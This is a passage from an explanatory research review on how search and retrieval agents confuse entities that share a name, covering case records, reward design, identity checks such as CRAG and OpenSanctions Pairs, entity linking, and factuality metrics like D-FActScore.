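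When looking for Katie Sagona, StepSearch first found Chris Sagona, a journalist, and Marina Sagona, an artist. Because it had found nothing about Katie Sagona's acting, it searched for "Katie Sagona acting career". The new results included actresses such as Katie Wright and Danielle Savre, but nobody called Sagona. Ning, Li and Kong saw the same problem with research papers, where adding detail to a query could retrieve documents that matched the detail but not the name.

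StepSearch and AutoSearch both found only other actresses. StepSearch answered "actress", while AutoSearch answered "child actor", as the test required. The question had described Sagona as someone who acted as a child, so the right answer only restated the question.

The third record includes a definite mistake about a place. The question was "Are Umm Al-Tuyour, Hama Governorate and Sharqliyya both located in the same country?" StepSearch searched for "Umm Al-Tuyour country", got passages about the Saudi town of Turaif and the Palestinian village of Umm al-Tut, and concluded that Umm Al-Tuyour was in Saudi Arabia. It then found that Hama Governorate was in Syria and looked up Sharqliyya, a Syrian village. Those findings imply the answer "no", but StepSearch answered "Syria".

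The word "both" suggests that the question names two places, not three. "Umm Al-Tuyour, Hama Governorate" is probably a single name, in which the governorate identifies the village just as "Ontario" identifies one of the Harrowmeres. StepSearch split the name in two and so dropped the detail that could have corrected its first search. Sun and colleagues also count three places. AutoSearch used the whole question as its query but retrieved no document titled "Umm Al-Tuyour". It still answered "yes" correctly, and the governorate's name in the question may have been enough for it to do so.

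### Was the second Ural search redundant?

Sun and colleagues criticise HiPRAG for searching again to verify a conclusion it had already reached. They are right that the second search added nothing, since it repeated the first, but checking was reasonable because the agent had no document about either university. It would have done better to search for each university separately and compare the title of each page it found with the name in the question.

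Extra searches take time and can also lower accuracy. When Sun and colleagues made a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model search a fixed number of times, its accuracy on one multi-hop test peaked at three searches and then fell. AutoSearch, built on a 7-billion-parameter model, averaged 48.0% exact matches with 1.27 searches per question, while the better version of Search-R1 averaged 46.8% with 2.36.

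These scores measure whether the answer is right, not whether the evidence is about the right entity. The training reward has the same limitation. During training, the agent writes a provisional answer after every search. If t is the first search after which that answer matches the reference, the efficiency reward is roughly:

- 0.4/t − 0.05 for each search up to and including that one
- −0.1 for each search after it
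- 0.025 for each search if the agent never finds the right answer

The agent also gets 1 point for a correct final answer and up to 1 point for improvements in its provisional answers. The next table compares stopping after one search with searching once more as a check. It leaves out the small rewards for correct formatting and the formula's exceptions for the last steps.

| Outcome | Efficiency reward | Answer rewards | Total |
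|---|---|---|---|
| Right after one search, then stops | 0.35 | 2 | 2.35 |
| Right after one search, then checks | 0.25 | 2 | 2.25 |
| Wrong after one search, then stops | 0.025 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Wrong after one search, corrected by the check | 0.30 | 2 | 2.30 |
| Wrong after one search, still wrong after the check | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

This reward still encourages some checking. If the first answer is wrong 10% of the time and a check corrects 60% of those errors, checking every answer raises the average reward from 2.118 to 2.165. If fewer than about 7% of first answers are wrong, the agent gets a higher average reward by stopping without a check.

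An answer counts as right regardless of the evidence behind it, so HiPRAG's "yes" would have counted as right after the first search. A second search that found Ural Federal University's own page would have given the answer a proper basis, but it would still have incurred a penalty of 0.1. Over many such questions, an agent could learn to skip this kind of check. Repeating an earlier search adds a further penalty of 0.05, which seems reasonable because repeating a query is a poor way to verify anything.

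When Sun and colleagues removed the efficiency reward from the training of their 3-billion-parameter model, the average number of searches rose from 1.36 to 3.28, while exact matches fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.3%. Searching more is therefore not a remedy when the agent has no reason to check which entity a page describes. It might work better to reward the agent for finding a page about the named entity, much as RARE rewards a model for picking out the helpful passage.

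### How one hop sets the next query

*Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) distinguishes bridge retrieval, which finds an intermediate entity, from answer retrieval, which finds the final evidence. The Gualeguaychú record contains both. The first search showed that the city is in the province of Entre Ríos, and both agents then searched for the region of Entre Ríos without mentioning the city. One of the first documents was about Gualeguay, a similarly named city. This did no harm because Gualeguay is in the same province, but a similarly named city in another province could have sent the second search to the wrong part of the country.

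HiPRAG found a page placing Entre Ríos in the Mesopotamia region but answered "central region". Sun and colleagues call this a hallucination, but the answer probably came from another retrieved document, which correctly reported that Entre Ríos belongs to a different sort of region, a political and economic association called the Center Region.

Suppose the user who asked about the architect of the library in Harrowmere, Ontario, wants to know which city the architect's college is in. Answering this takes three hops. The names below are invented.

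| Hop | Correct chain | Chain that starts from the Tasmanian page |
|---|---|---|
| Who designed the library? | Thomas Wray | Edith Carrow |
| Which college did that person attend? | Kelbrook College | Marchbank Institute |
| Which city is the college in? | Toronto | Melbourne |

In GRASP, a system built by Jenkins and colleagues, a separate sub-agent handles each hop, and none can reopen an earlier answer. If one sub-agent identified the wrong architect, all the later hops would rely on that mistake. This may partly explain why closely related wrong documents lowered multi-hop scores so much in NoisyBench.

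If each hop in a three-hop chain is right 90% of the time and any error makes the answer wrong, the whole chain is right with probability 0.9³ ≈ 0.73. If the agent also checks the entity at each hop and corrects 60% of the errors, each hop is right with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96, and the whole chain with probability 0.96³ ≈ 0.88.

This calculation assumes that errors and repairs are independent across hops, but errors probably cluster in questions with obscure or shared names. Suppose the agent gets every hop right in half of all questions, which contain only distinctive names, and gets each hop right 80% of the time in the other half. Average accuracy per hop is still 90%, but the share of correct three-hop chains is (1 + 0.8³)/2 ≈ 0.76 instead of 0.73.

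Attempts to correct a mix-up can repeat it, because a check that uses the same retriever may keep finding the same namesake. An agent can also reach the right answer by researching the wrong entity. If both colleges were in London, the agent would name the right city after researching the wrong architect.

Multiplying a constant per-hop accuracy across hops fits one set of results fairly well. When GRASP planned the right number of steps on MuSiQue, it correctly answered 57.2% of two-hop questions, 50.0% of three-hop questions and 35.1% of four-hop questions. The square, cube and fourth roots of these figures give per-hop accuracies of 76%, 79% and 77%. This match doesn't prove that hops succeed or fail independently, and some of the errors may be differences in wording.

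A 60% repair rate is probably optimistic unless the check is specific. In *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to rescue 213 failed runs by the model Kimi-K2.6 on questions about recent facts. Restarting from the original question fixed 9.4% of them. Returning to the step where an auditing system had located the error and telling the agent to reconsider its approach carefully fixed only 5.6%. Instructions written for the particular error fixed 17.4%. General advice may have done worse than a fresh start because a resumed run keeps the history that led to the mistake.

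### Errors that carry through a research run

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, traced errors through complete runs by six deep research agents, which plan, search repeatedly and write a report. They split each run into individual claims and actions and used software to check them. They deliberately used 100 hard questions, selecting 75 because two other agents had made many errors on them and altering another 25 so that they had no answer.

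Only five of the agents showed their plans, and between 0.2% and 1.8% of their planned actions built on an earlier unsupported claim. Even one such action can redirect the rest of a run. In Gemini's and OpenAI's agents, more than 57% of the errors that led to others occurred in the first third of the run. Salesforce's agent made more of its errors late. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) found that, among a system's components, those that summarise a single document made the fewest mistakes.

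The propagation figures probably miss many wrong-entity errors. Zhan and colleagues have no separate category for these errors, and their software mainly tests whether a retrieved document supports each claim. If the software failed to distinguish the two names, it could count a page about Ural State University as support for a claim about Ural Federal University.

Two of their other findings suggest why a later search may fail to correct an early mix-up. The agents used much less of the material they retrieved late in a run, even when its quality had improved. They also favoured information that many passages repeated. Among the most relevant quarter of topics in each run, they ignored 83.6% of those with few passages and 74.4% of those with many. An agent that needs information about the Ontario library is therefore more likely to overlook it if one passage describes that library and five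 describe the Tasmanian one.

Geography may be especially difficult. Of eleven subject areas, geography and environment had the highest share of candidate questions hard enough to enter the test, at 75%, though it had few candidates.

### Right answers with faulty steps

These problems can also arise without search. In *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient*, Chu, Damm and colleagues (2026) gave three models 866 multi-hop questions, with all the evidence needed to answer them and some distracting text. Human annotators judged every step of the 2,598 responses.

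The models answered 2,114 questions correctly, but only 1,914 responses had reliable reasoning throughout. At least 200 of the correct answers (9%) therefore had faulty reasoning. In 28 of these, the reasoning either addressed something other than the question or did not establish the answer.

Another problem, found in 145 responses, was that the evidence supported every reasoning step, but the steps either did not lead to the answer given or answered a different question. In 51 of these responses, the model pursued a different target from the one in the question, which is the closest equivalent here to researching the wrong entity. In another 69, it worked out the right answer and then gave a different one. For example, when asked which film's director was born first, Qwen3-8B established that the director of *Moonstruck* was born before the director of *Please Give*, but answered *Please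 Give*.

Ordinary grounding checks detected few of these errors. When Chu and colleagues set three such checks to flag no more than 5% of reliable responses, the best one flagged 11.0% of the 145 cases. A model that compared the reasoning with the question, without seeing the evidence, flagged 66.7% of the 51 cases with the wrong target.

That comparison would probably have missed the Ural error, because HiPRAG's conclusion used the same name as the question, "Ural Federal University". The name didn't match the titles of the documents, so a check would have had to compare the conclusion with those titles.

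Agents that search the live web also make mistakes even when they reach the right answer. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, examined 2,790 runs by agents built on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Of the successful runs, 36.9% contained at least one error that affected the path to the answer. Gaps in evidence were the most common error. Missed checks were rarer, but runs that contained them were more likely to fail, which gives some support to HiPRAG's emphasis on verification.

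### Counts of wrong-entity errors

Few researchers have counted agents' wrong-entity errors separately. Liang and colleagues assigned one main cause to each of 1,243 failed runs by eight models. One of their six causes, entity-relation misbinding, covers facts attached to the wrong target, including facts about a different entity with the same name. Three other causes account for 69.1% of the failures, so misbinding and the remaining two together account for 30.9%. Misbinding also includes wrong dates, roles and relations, so confusion between namesakes must account for less than 30.9%. Across all causes, the agents made another 16.7 tool calls on average after the decisive error.

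*GlobalRAG* (2025) attributes 28.45% of 1,072 failures by Search-R1 to searches that drifted from their target. A namesake may cause such drift, but the category is much broader. How early a run goes wrong depends on the task. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports that about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp, a test of hard-to-find facts, became unrecoverable before the agent had found a reliable search direction, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a test of more general assistant tasks.

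Jenkins and colleagues made the most direct count, reading 50 of GRASP's answers that were marked wrong on MuSiQue. Two errors resulted from retrieving the wrong entry in the system's index. Six more cases involved entities with the same name, but there the mistakes were in MuSiQue's reference answers, which confused, for example, Atlanta, Georgia, with Atlanta, Michigan, and the painter Francis Bacon with the philosopher. GRASP was marked wrong for distinguishing between such entities, and training an agent to match those answers would reward it for confusing them.

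## Checking identity before a document is used: OpenSanctions Pairs and entity linking

The search agents might have avoided some of their mistakes by checking each document before relying on it. An early method of this kind is Corrective RAG, or CRAG, which Yan, Gu and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*. A small language model, the evaluator, scores each retrieved document from −1 to 1 for its relevance to the question. On PopQA, the scores led to one of three actions:

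- **Correct:** at least one document scores above 0.59. The system splits the documents into short strips and keeps the most relevant ones.
- **Incorrect:** every document scores below −0.99. The system discards them all and searches the web.
- **Ambiguous:** anything in between. The system combines the best strips with web results.

CRAG raised the accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on PopQA from 50.5% to 54.9%. Its evaluator correctly judged the quality of the retrieved documents 84.3% of the time, compared with 64.7% for the best ChatGPT prompt.

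### Why a namesake can pass a relevance grade

For the question about the library in Harrowmere, Ontario, the Tasmanian page is on topic, so it could easily score above 0.59. A single score that high stops CRAG from searching the web. The same evaluator then picks the strips, so it would probably keep the wrong opening date. Even a score of 0 would only make the result "Ambiguous", in which case CRAG still keeps the page's best strips.

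The training data could have taught the evaluator something about identity, because the positive examples came from the Wikipedia page about the question's subject and the negative ones came from other search results, which may have included namesakes. But PopQA questions often identify the subject only by name, as in "What is Henry Feilden's occupation?", so the evaluator had little other information about which person was meant.

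A later test suggests that the evaluator learned mainly to match names. Yalavarthi (2026), in *Open-Source Reproduction and Explainability Analysis of Corrective Retrieval Augmented Generation*, estimated how much each word raised or lowered the evaluator's score in nine examples. The word "Henry" raised the score by 0.150 when the text was Feilden's own article and lowered it by 0.280 when the text was about mitochondria. The sample is small and includes no namesakes, but if the evaluator does rely mostly on matching names, it is poorly suited to telling apart two people with the same name.

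Yalavarthi also found that the system's accuracy was only 78.1% on questions graded "Correct". On 40 questions about people's religion, accuracy was only 5.0%, although "Correct" was the most common grade. Yalavarthi attributes this to passages that were on topic but did not contain the answer, a broader problem than confused names.

The corrective search can also introduce a document about a namesake. In Yalavarthi's version, if looking up a name on Wikipedia fails, the system tries adding a description such as "(politician)". If the question is about a painter, this could retrieve the page of a politician with the same name.

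### Comparing two records

An identity check tests whether two descriptions refer to the same person or thing. Banks have to do this when they compare customers with sanctions lists, because an innocent customer may share a name with someone on a list.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) provides 755,540 pairs of records for testing such checks. The records come from 293 sources, including sanctions lists, registers of politicians and company registries. Software first found pairs with similar names, shared identity numbers or other common features, so even records that don't match are often hard to tell apart. Analysts at OpenSanctions, which combines these lists, then judged whether the records in each pair matched.

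One pair is two men called Khalid Mehmood on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons. They have addresses in different cities, different fathers' names and different national identity numbers. OpenSanctions' rule-based software still gave the pair a match score of 0.98, close to the maximum.

Smith and colleagues told language models to look for conflicts between records instead of similarities. Different dates or identity numbers and other incompatible details count as conflicts, but spelling variations and missing details do not. If a model finds no conflict between the records, it must label them a match.

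They scored the results mainly by F1, which combines precision (here, the share of pairs labelled as matches that really match) and recall (the share of real matches found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, had a precision of 98.60% and a recall of 97.86%, for an F1 of 98.23%. Software had optimised its prompt by testing variations on 200 pairs. The optimised prompt kept the rule about conflicts but was less than a third as long as the original.

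These scores look better than they should because 76.9% of the pairs match, so a program that always answered "same" would get an F1 of 87.0%. Also, about a third of all pairs are matches that follow automatically from an analyst's decision about another pair. If all of the 14B model's errors were on the remaining pairs, its F1 on those would still be high, at about 96.8%.

For namesakes, a more useful measure is how often a method merges records that don't match. The last two columns below are calculated from the published results.

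| Method | F1 | Non-matching pairs merged | Matching pairs kept apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based software | 91.33% | 62% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 94.05% | 37% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek 14B, original prompt | 97.76% | 13% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek 14B, optimised prompt | 98.23% | 5% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.95% | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.45% | 3% | 8.0% |

The rule-based software merged most of the non-matching pairs and still had an F1 above 91%. Claude Opus 4.5 merged the fewest of these pairs but also left the most matching pairs unmerged. According to Smith and colleagues, the language models' errors came mainly from names written in different scripts and from treating small data-entry mistakes, such as a date off by one, as real conflicts.

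### Why web pages are harder

A record has labelled fields, so software can compare one birth date with another. A web passage may contain three dates and two cities without making clear which person or organisation each belongs to, and a system has to work that out before it can compare them. The typical record in *OpenSanctions Pairs* has only five completed fields, but a short passage may have no identifying details. The question may also contain few details. For example, "the public library in Harrowmere, Ontario" gives only a name, a type of institution and a province.

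Banks also face the harder version of this problem when they search the news for accusations against a customer. *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance* (2026) describes a system for this task. Examples labelled with the right person are scarce, so the system relies on a language model's general knowledge to judge whether an article is about the customer. A mistake in this judgment can be serious, as in the Aachen case, where Google's AI attributed another professor's conviction to a doctor.

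### Linking a name to an entry

Entity linking, which two of the AmbER retrievers used, offers a way to do the comparison with ordinary text, by matching each name to an entry in a reference list such as Wikipedia. Polat, Daza and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Don't Train*, tested a version with four steps:

1. The system marks the name and keeps the surrounding text as context.
2. A retriever finds up to 16 candidate entries, each with a title and a short description.
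3. A language model compares the descriptions with the context.
4. The model picks one candidate or answers "None of the candidates".

A question-answering system could do this for both the name in the question and the name in a retrieved passage. If the names link to different entries, the passage is probably about the wrong entity.

Across nine test sets, Polat and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini had an average F1 of 86.3% when it chose from candidates found by BM25, and 88.5% when the candidates came from a trained embedding retriever. Taking the retriever's top candidate directly, without GPT-5.4-mini, gave 82.3%.

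The second stage helps a lot with obscure namesakes. On a test set of names that usually refer to something more famous, BM25 ranked the right entry first only 12.3% of the time, but included it among the top 16 candidates 84.0% of the time. GPT-5.4-mini then used the context to choose among them and reached an F1 of 74.8%. With the trained retriever's candidates it reached 83.8%, compared with 66.3% for the retriever alone.

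Some errors still came from favoring the more famous entity. In several reports about football matches, GPT-5.4-mini linked "England" to the country even though the national football team was among the candidates.

GPT-5.4-mini was weaker at abstaining. BM25 missed the right entry in 9.6% of cases, and the model correctly answered "None of the candidates" in only 45.3% of these, averaged across the test sets. A second version of F1 counts correct abstentions as successes, which raises the BM25 result from 86.3% to 90.7% even though the system links the same number of names correctly. The study left out names that have no entry in the reference list, as might be the case for a small-town library.

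Other names in the same sentence can also help check a link. Hou, Zhang and Meng (2025), in *Harnessing Deep LLM Participation for Robust Entity Linking*, had a language model review each link alongside the links for all the other names, and choose again if one didn't fit. For example, if a passage mentions Harrowmere and Hobart, the capital of Tasmania, a link from Harrowmere to the Ontario town should look suspicious. Their full system, which also changed how candidates were found, had an average F1 of 82.5% across ten test sets, compared with 79.9% for an earlier method based on a language model, though it did slightly worse on three of the ten.

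### Place names

Places have an advantage over people and companies because each one lies inside a larger place. *Do We Still Need Gazetteers in the Era of LLMs?* (Horde-Vo, Duckham and He, 2026) tested whether this helps embedding models identify place names. The study used a gazetteer (a reference list of places) with 51,249 entries and found that 17.1% of the names were ambiguous.

The simpler method used an embedding model to compare the name and its context with every entry at once. The other method used the model to find likely continents, then countries within them, then provinces and finally cities, keeping several candidates at each level.

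On local newspaper articles with many ambiguous names, the stepwise search raised the share of places assigned to the right country from 27% to 71% for one embedding model, BGE, but only from 52% to 56% for a stronger model, EmbeddingGemma. The share of places located to within 161 kilometres (100 miles) rose from 22% to 35% for BGE but fell from 47% to 36% for EmbeddingGemma. Horde-Vo and colleagues suggest that the models represent provinces and districts poorly, so the search can choose the wrong one before it reaches the right town.

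This method suits the two Harrowmeres because they are in different countries. It would help less with the two Adams Townships, which are both in Ohio.

A language model can also search a gazetteer itself. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (Cafferata, Demarco and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent that searches the GeoNames database, within one country if necessary, and uses the document's context to select an entry. The agent records its reasons, which makes mistakes easier for a person to find. But it cannot select a village that GeoNames doesn't list.

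### Two colleges called Kelbrook

In the earlier invented example, the architect of the Ontario library attended Kelbrook College in Toronto. Suppose there is also a Kelbrook College in Leeds, and a user asks when the Toronto college began teaching architecture. A search returns three pages, each about a "Kelbrook College". The system compares them with a reference record for the Toronto college.

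| Detail | Toronto record | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Toronto | Leeds | Toronto | Not given |
| Founded | 1886 | 1921 | 1887 | Not given |
| Parent body | Lakeshore University | Northmoor University | None | Not given |
| Architecture taught since | Not given | 1925 | 1902 | 1911 |

Page 1 is easy to reject because the city, founding date and parent body all differ. A different city alone would not be enough, since a college can have campuses in two cities.

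Page 2 is harder to judge, because a strict search for conflicts would find two. But suppose the page was written in 1910, and the college received its charter in 1886, admitted its first students in 1887 and joined Lakeshore University in 1924. Those dates explain both differences, and the page is about the right college. A good check therefore has to consider when each statement was true and what "founded" means.

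Page 3 has no details to compare. Under the rule that Smith and colleagues used, it would count as a match because nothing conflicts, and the system might answer 1911. That rule makes sense for sanctions records, which usually have several fields and can be reviewed by an analyst. It is much riskier for a short passage whose only identifying detail is a shared name. A rule that required at least one matching detail besides the name would reject page 3 even if it were about the Toronto college.

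The system could instead leave page 3 unresolved and look for more evidence. The page's title might identify the college, just as adding titles helped retrievers find the right research papers. The web address or the rest of the document might also identify it. If none of these does, the system can answer 1902 from page 2. If page 3 were the only result, the system should report that it could not establish which college the date refers to.

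The model should probably compare each detail explicitly, because the models in MisleadQA often failed to detect a mismatch even when the passage stated it.

### False merges and false splits

Treating a page about the Leeds college as evidence about the Toronto one is a false merge, and rejecting page 2 would be a false split. The right balance between these errors depends on how much harm each would do.

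Let p be the probability that a page is about the right entity, M the cost of a false merge and S the cost of a false split. Using the page has an expected cost of (1 − p)M, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pS. Using it is better when:

p > M / (M + S)

If a false merge is four times as bad as a false split, the system should use the page only if p, the probability that the page is about the right entity, is above 0.8. If the page accuses someone of a crime, a false merge is much worse, so the threshold should be close to 1.

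Sanctions screening has the opposite priority, because a missed match could let a sanctioned person through, while a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. OpenSanctions' rule-based software counts a pair as a match if its score is above 0.15. If that score were an accurate probability, this threshold would treat a missed match as nearly six times as bad as a false alarm. The low threshold helps explain why the software merges so many non-matching pairs, and why a question-answering system shouldn't simply copy its settings.

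False splits can do harm too, because a namesake's page misleads models far more often when the gold passage is missing, as in MisleadQA.

A system can keep both errors low. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* describes a system that collects facts from a language model and assigns them to entities. For each name, a model can choose an existing entity, declare a new one or return "unsure". The researchers checked samples of its decisions by hand.

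| Decision | Correct |
|---|---|
| Merged entities with the same name | 98 of 100 |
| Merged entities with different names | 91 of 100 |
| Kept entities with the same name apart | 100 of 100 |
| Left no duplicate of an entity among similar names | 95 of 100 |

The system kept 309 entities called "Faculty of Law" separate, one for each university. It did this partly through a second check, which compares a new entity's description with those of existing entities that have exactly the same name. Without this check, the system wrongly merged 5 of 100 new entities with existing ones.

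The same study shows how false splits can distort an answer. The eurozone had 21 members, but a version of the system that identified entities only by name listed 365 because it treated different names for the same country as different members. The full system listed 30, and the researchers attribute some of the excess to confusion between countries and their governments.

A system can also resolve identities before anyone asks a question. *Follow the Entities* (Jeong, Jauhar and colleagues, 2026) builds a map that links each person, project or product to the documents that mention it. The software links each name it finds to an existing entity, adds a new entity or leaves the name unresolved. An unresolved name creates no link, but an agent can still find the document by searching.

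On a test with company documents, the map raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 65.6 to 76.6. The gain reflects easier navigation in general, so it doesn't show how many namesakes the map kept apart. Building the map with GPT-5.5 cost up to $4,732 for 2,819 documents. A cheaper model built one for no more than $75, and GPT-5.5 scored 73.6 with it.

False merges are especially harmful in the map because many questions share it. Treating the two Kelbrook Colleges as one could mislead an agent on every later question about either college, while an agent might only need an extra search to find page 3 if it were left unlinked.

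## Checking a finished answer against its sources: D-FActScore and citation audits

If an identity check misses a wrong-entity document, the last chance to catch the mistake is to compare the finished answer with its sources, as the Munich court thought Google could have done with its AI Overviews. But a common method of comparison can give a perfect score to an answer that mixes up two people.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements with one piece of information each. They then checked each fact separately against a trusted source. If A is the list of atomic facts and C is the source, the score is:

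FActScore = (number of facts in A that C supports) / |A|

Human annotators used this method to check biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored 71.5%. PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of the sentences that Wikipedia supported and 37.6% of those it did not, so the presence of a citation did not indicate whether a sentence was right.

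Checking one biography by hand cost $4, so Min and colleagues also automated the process. For each of the three systems they tested, the best automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score. According to *OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025), the original software searches Wikipedia for the person's name together with the atomic fact, and a language model judges from the top five passages whether the fact is true. If several people share the name, those passages can come from different people's pages.

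### A perfect score for a biography of two men

Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, describe a biography of Dick Hanley written by a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. According to the biography, he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer named Dick Hanley, and the death year to a man of the same name in American football. Wikipedia has a page on each man, so every fact has support and the FActScore is 100%.

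Another biography, which also scored 100%, combined three men called John Hemming. It began with a historian and explorer born in 1935, then added the schooling of a second John Hemming and the physics degree of a third.

Citation recall, the share of sentences supported by the documents they cite, has the same weakness. In a biography of Hanley, one sentence can give the swimmer's birth and correctly cite his page, while the next gives the other man's death and correctly cites that man's page. Chiang and Lee did not see high citation recall hide a mix-up in their tests, but only because the models cited poorly, with citation recall ranging from 55% to 73%.

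### How D-FActScore works

Chiang and Lee propose a revised score, D-FActScore, which has four steps:

1. Split the text into atomic facts.
2. Group the facts that a reader with no background knowledge would take to be about the same person.
3. For each group, find the person whose page supports the most facts.
4. Check every fact in the group against that person's page only.

If Aᵢ is a group of facts and Cᵢ is the page matched to it, the score is:

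D-FActScore = (1/|A|) Σᵢ (number of facts in Aᵢ that Cᵢ supports)

Suppose Thomas Wray, the architect from the earlier invented example, shares his name with a botanist. A system writes: "Thomas Wray was an architect. He was born in 1884 and attended Kelbrook College. He wrote a guide to mosses and died in 1952."

| Fact | Architect's page supports it | Botanist's page supports it |
|---|---|---|
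| He was an architect | Yes | No |
| He was born in 1884 | Yes | No |
| He attended Kelbrook College | Yes | No |
| He wrote a guide to mosses | No | Yes |
| He died in 1952 | No | Yes |

Each fact has at least one page that supports it, so the FActScore is 5/5 = 100%. D-FActScore puts all five facts in one group because the text reads as if it were about one man. The architect's page supports three of them, more than any other page, so the score is 3/5 = 60%. If the text had introduced the botanist as another man of the same name, there would be two groups and the score would be (3 + 2)/5 = 100%.

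D-FActScore still doesn't check whether the text is about the person the user asked for. If someone asks about the architect and gets an accurate biography of the botanist, step 3 will pick the botanist's page and the score will be 100%. Choosing the page this way was reasonable in the original experiment, where the prompts gave only an ambiguous name. When the question identifies the person, the check should use that person's page from the start, and this biography would then score near zero.

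### Results for systems that retrieve documents

Chiang and Lee collected 500 names from Wikipedia, shared by an average of 4.6 people each. For each name, a retriever found five passages, and a model wrote a biography from them. Each passage came with its page title, which sometimes identified the person, as in "Dick Hanley (Swimmer)".

Annotators checked 100 biographies from each of three models. The last two columns give averages per biography.

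| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People whose facts appear | People a reader could tell apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.7 | 1.0 |

The Llama model beat Tulu on FActScore but did worse on D-FActScore. It often copied sentences from the passages, which kept individual facts accurate, but it was worse at telling the people apart. These models date from 2023, so their error rates are mainly of historical interest, but the flaw in FActScore does not depend on the model's age.

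An automatic version of D-FActScore ranked the three models in the same order but missed much of the mixing. For the Llama model, the gap between FActScore and D-FActScore was 16.4 points with human annotators and 8.9 points with the automatic version, which considers only people whose pages are among the five retrieved passages.

D-FActScore also takes more work than FActScore because it checks each fact against every candidate. A biography had about 21 facts, and the retrieved passages covered 2.2 people with the right name on average. That is about 46 checks per biography, compared with 21 for FActScore.

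### Finding which component made a mistake

In current research agents, information passes through several components before it reaches the report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* audits three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In each, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher writes notes from the results, and an orchestrator assembles the report.

The audit compares each sentence a component writes with the material that component received. A language model looks for supporting passages in that material, then checks their citations. It sorts mistakes into four types:

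- **Hallucination:** the material does not fully support the sentence.
- **Uncited input:** the sentence relies on material that had no citation.
- **Uncited output:** the material had a citation, but the sentence has none.
- **Insufficient citations:** the sentence cites some of the sources it relies on but leaves out others.

The audit traces a mistake in the final report by checking the orchestrator first. If the orchestrator's sentence matches its input, the audit checks the component that supplied that input, and so on back to the component that introduced the mistake.

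The table shows the percentage of sampled text with a mistake, based on 20 research questions. AI-Q's search summaries combine several documents, while those of the other two systems cover one page each.

| Component | Documents used | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search snippets (copied text) | One | 3.8 | 6.4 | – |
| Search summaries | One; several in AI-Q | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
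| Researcher | Several | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Reporter (writes the first draft) | Several | – | 61.6 | – |
| Orchestrator | Several | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Components that worked from one document made far fewer mistakes. Differences between the underlying models may explain some of this gap, but not all of it. MS-Agent's page summaries had the lowest error rate even though they came from its weakest model, GPT-5 nano. TrajectoryKit used the same model throughout, and its error rate rose from 14.9% for page summaries to 92.5% for the orchestrator.

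Some of the advantage comes from an easier task, because copied text is hard to get wrong and a component given only one page can't cite the wrong one. The automatic labels are also imperfect, matching human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

In a follow-up test, AI-Q's orchestrator received snippets from the cited pages instead of the researcher's notes. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to 69.7%, and citation precision, which measures whether the citations are relevant, rose from 87.6% to 94.1%. The recall figures have standard errors of about four points, so some of the gain in recall could be due to chance.

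#### Why a namesake passes every step

Working from one document at a time should also make it easier to track which entity each fact is about. But this audit would not catch a document about the wrong entity, because it treats each component's input as correct.

Suppose a question is about Ontario, but the searcher copies the 1911 date from the Tasmanian page. The researcher's note matches the snippet and the final report matches the note, so every component passes its check.

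In one case from the audit, an AI-Q search summary included a made-up claim that the US Space Force planned to share tracking data. The researcher and orchestrator repeated the claim, with links to real articles, and both passed their own tests. The audit could still trace the mistake to the search summary because none of the retrieved pages contained the claim. The Tasmanian page does contain the 1911 date, so the audit would find no such mismatch there.

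### Agreeing with the sources but not with the facts

*Wiki Live Challenge* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared research agents' statements with both the pages they cited and Wikipedia. (This is not the team behind RAMDocs or MisleadQA.) The agents were told not to use Wikipedia and wrote articles on 100 subjects, each of which had a recent Wikipedia article that had passed the site's review for "Good Articles".

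A statement can agree with a source, conflict with it, or do neither. The table shows four of the systems.

| System | Conflicts with cited pages | Conflicts with Wikipedia | Statements that cited pages support |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain with GPT-4.1 | 2.94% | 24.69% | 7.34% |
| LangChain with GPT-5 | 3.14% | 10.45% | 67.60% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Deep Research | 4.23% | 7.62% | 66.98% |
| Qwen3 Max Deep Research | 6.87% | 10.41% | 61.44% |

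LangChain with GPT-4.1 had the lowest rate of conflict with its cited pages and the highest rate of conflict with Wikipedia. Wang and colleagues suggest that it repeated false information from the pages it retrieved. But the system gave few citations (last column), and a statement without a citation can't conflict with a cited page, so many of its mistakes may have come from the model's memory instead.

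With GPT-5, the same framework had nearly the same rate of conflict with its sources, but those sources supported about nine times as many of its statements. An audit that counts only contradictions would therefore miss most of the difference between the two setups.

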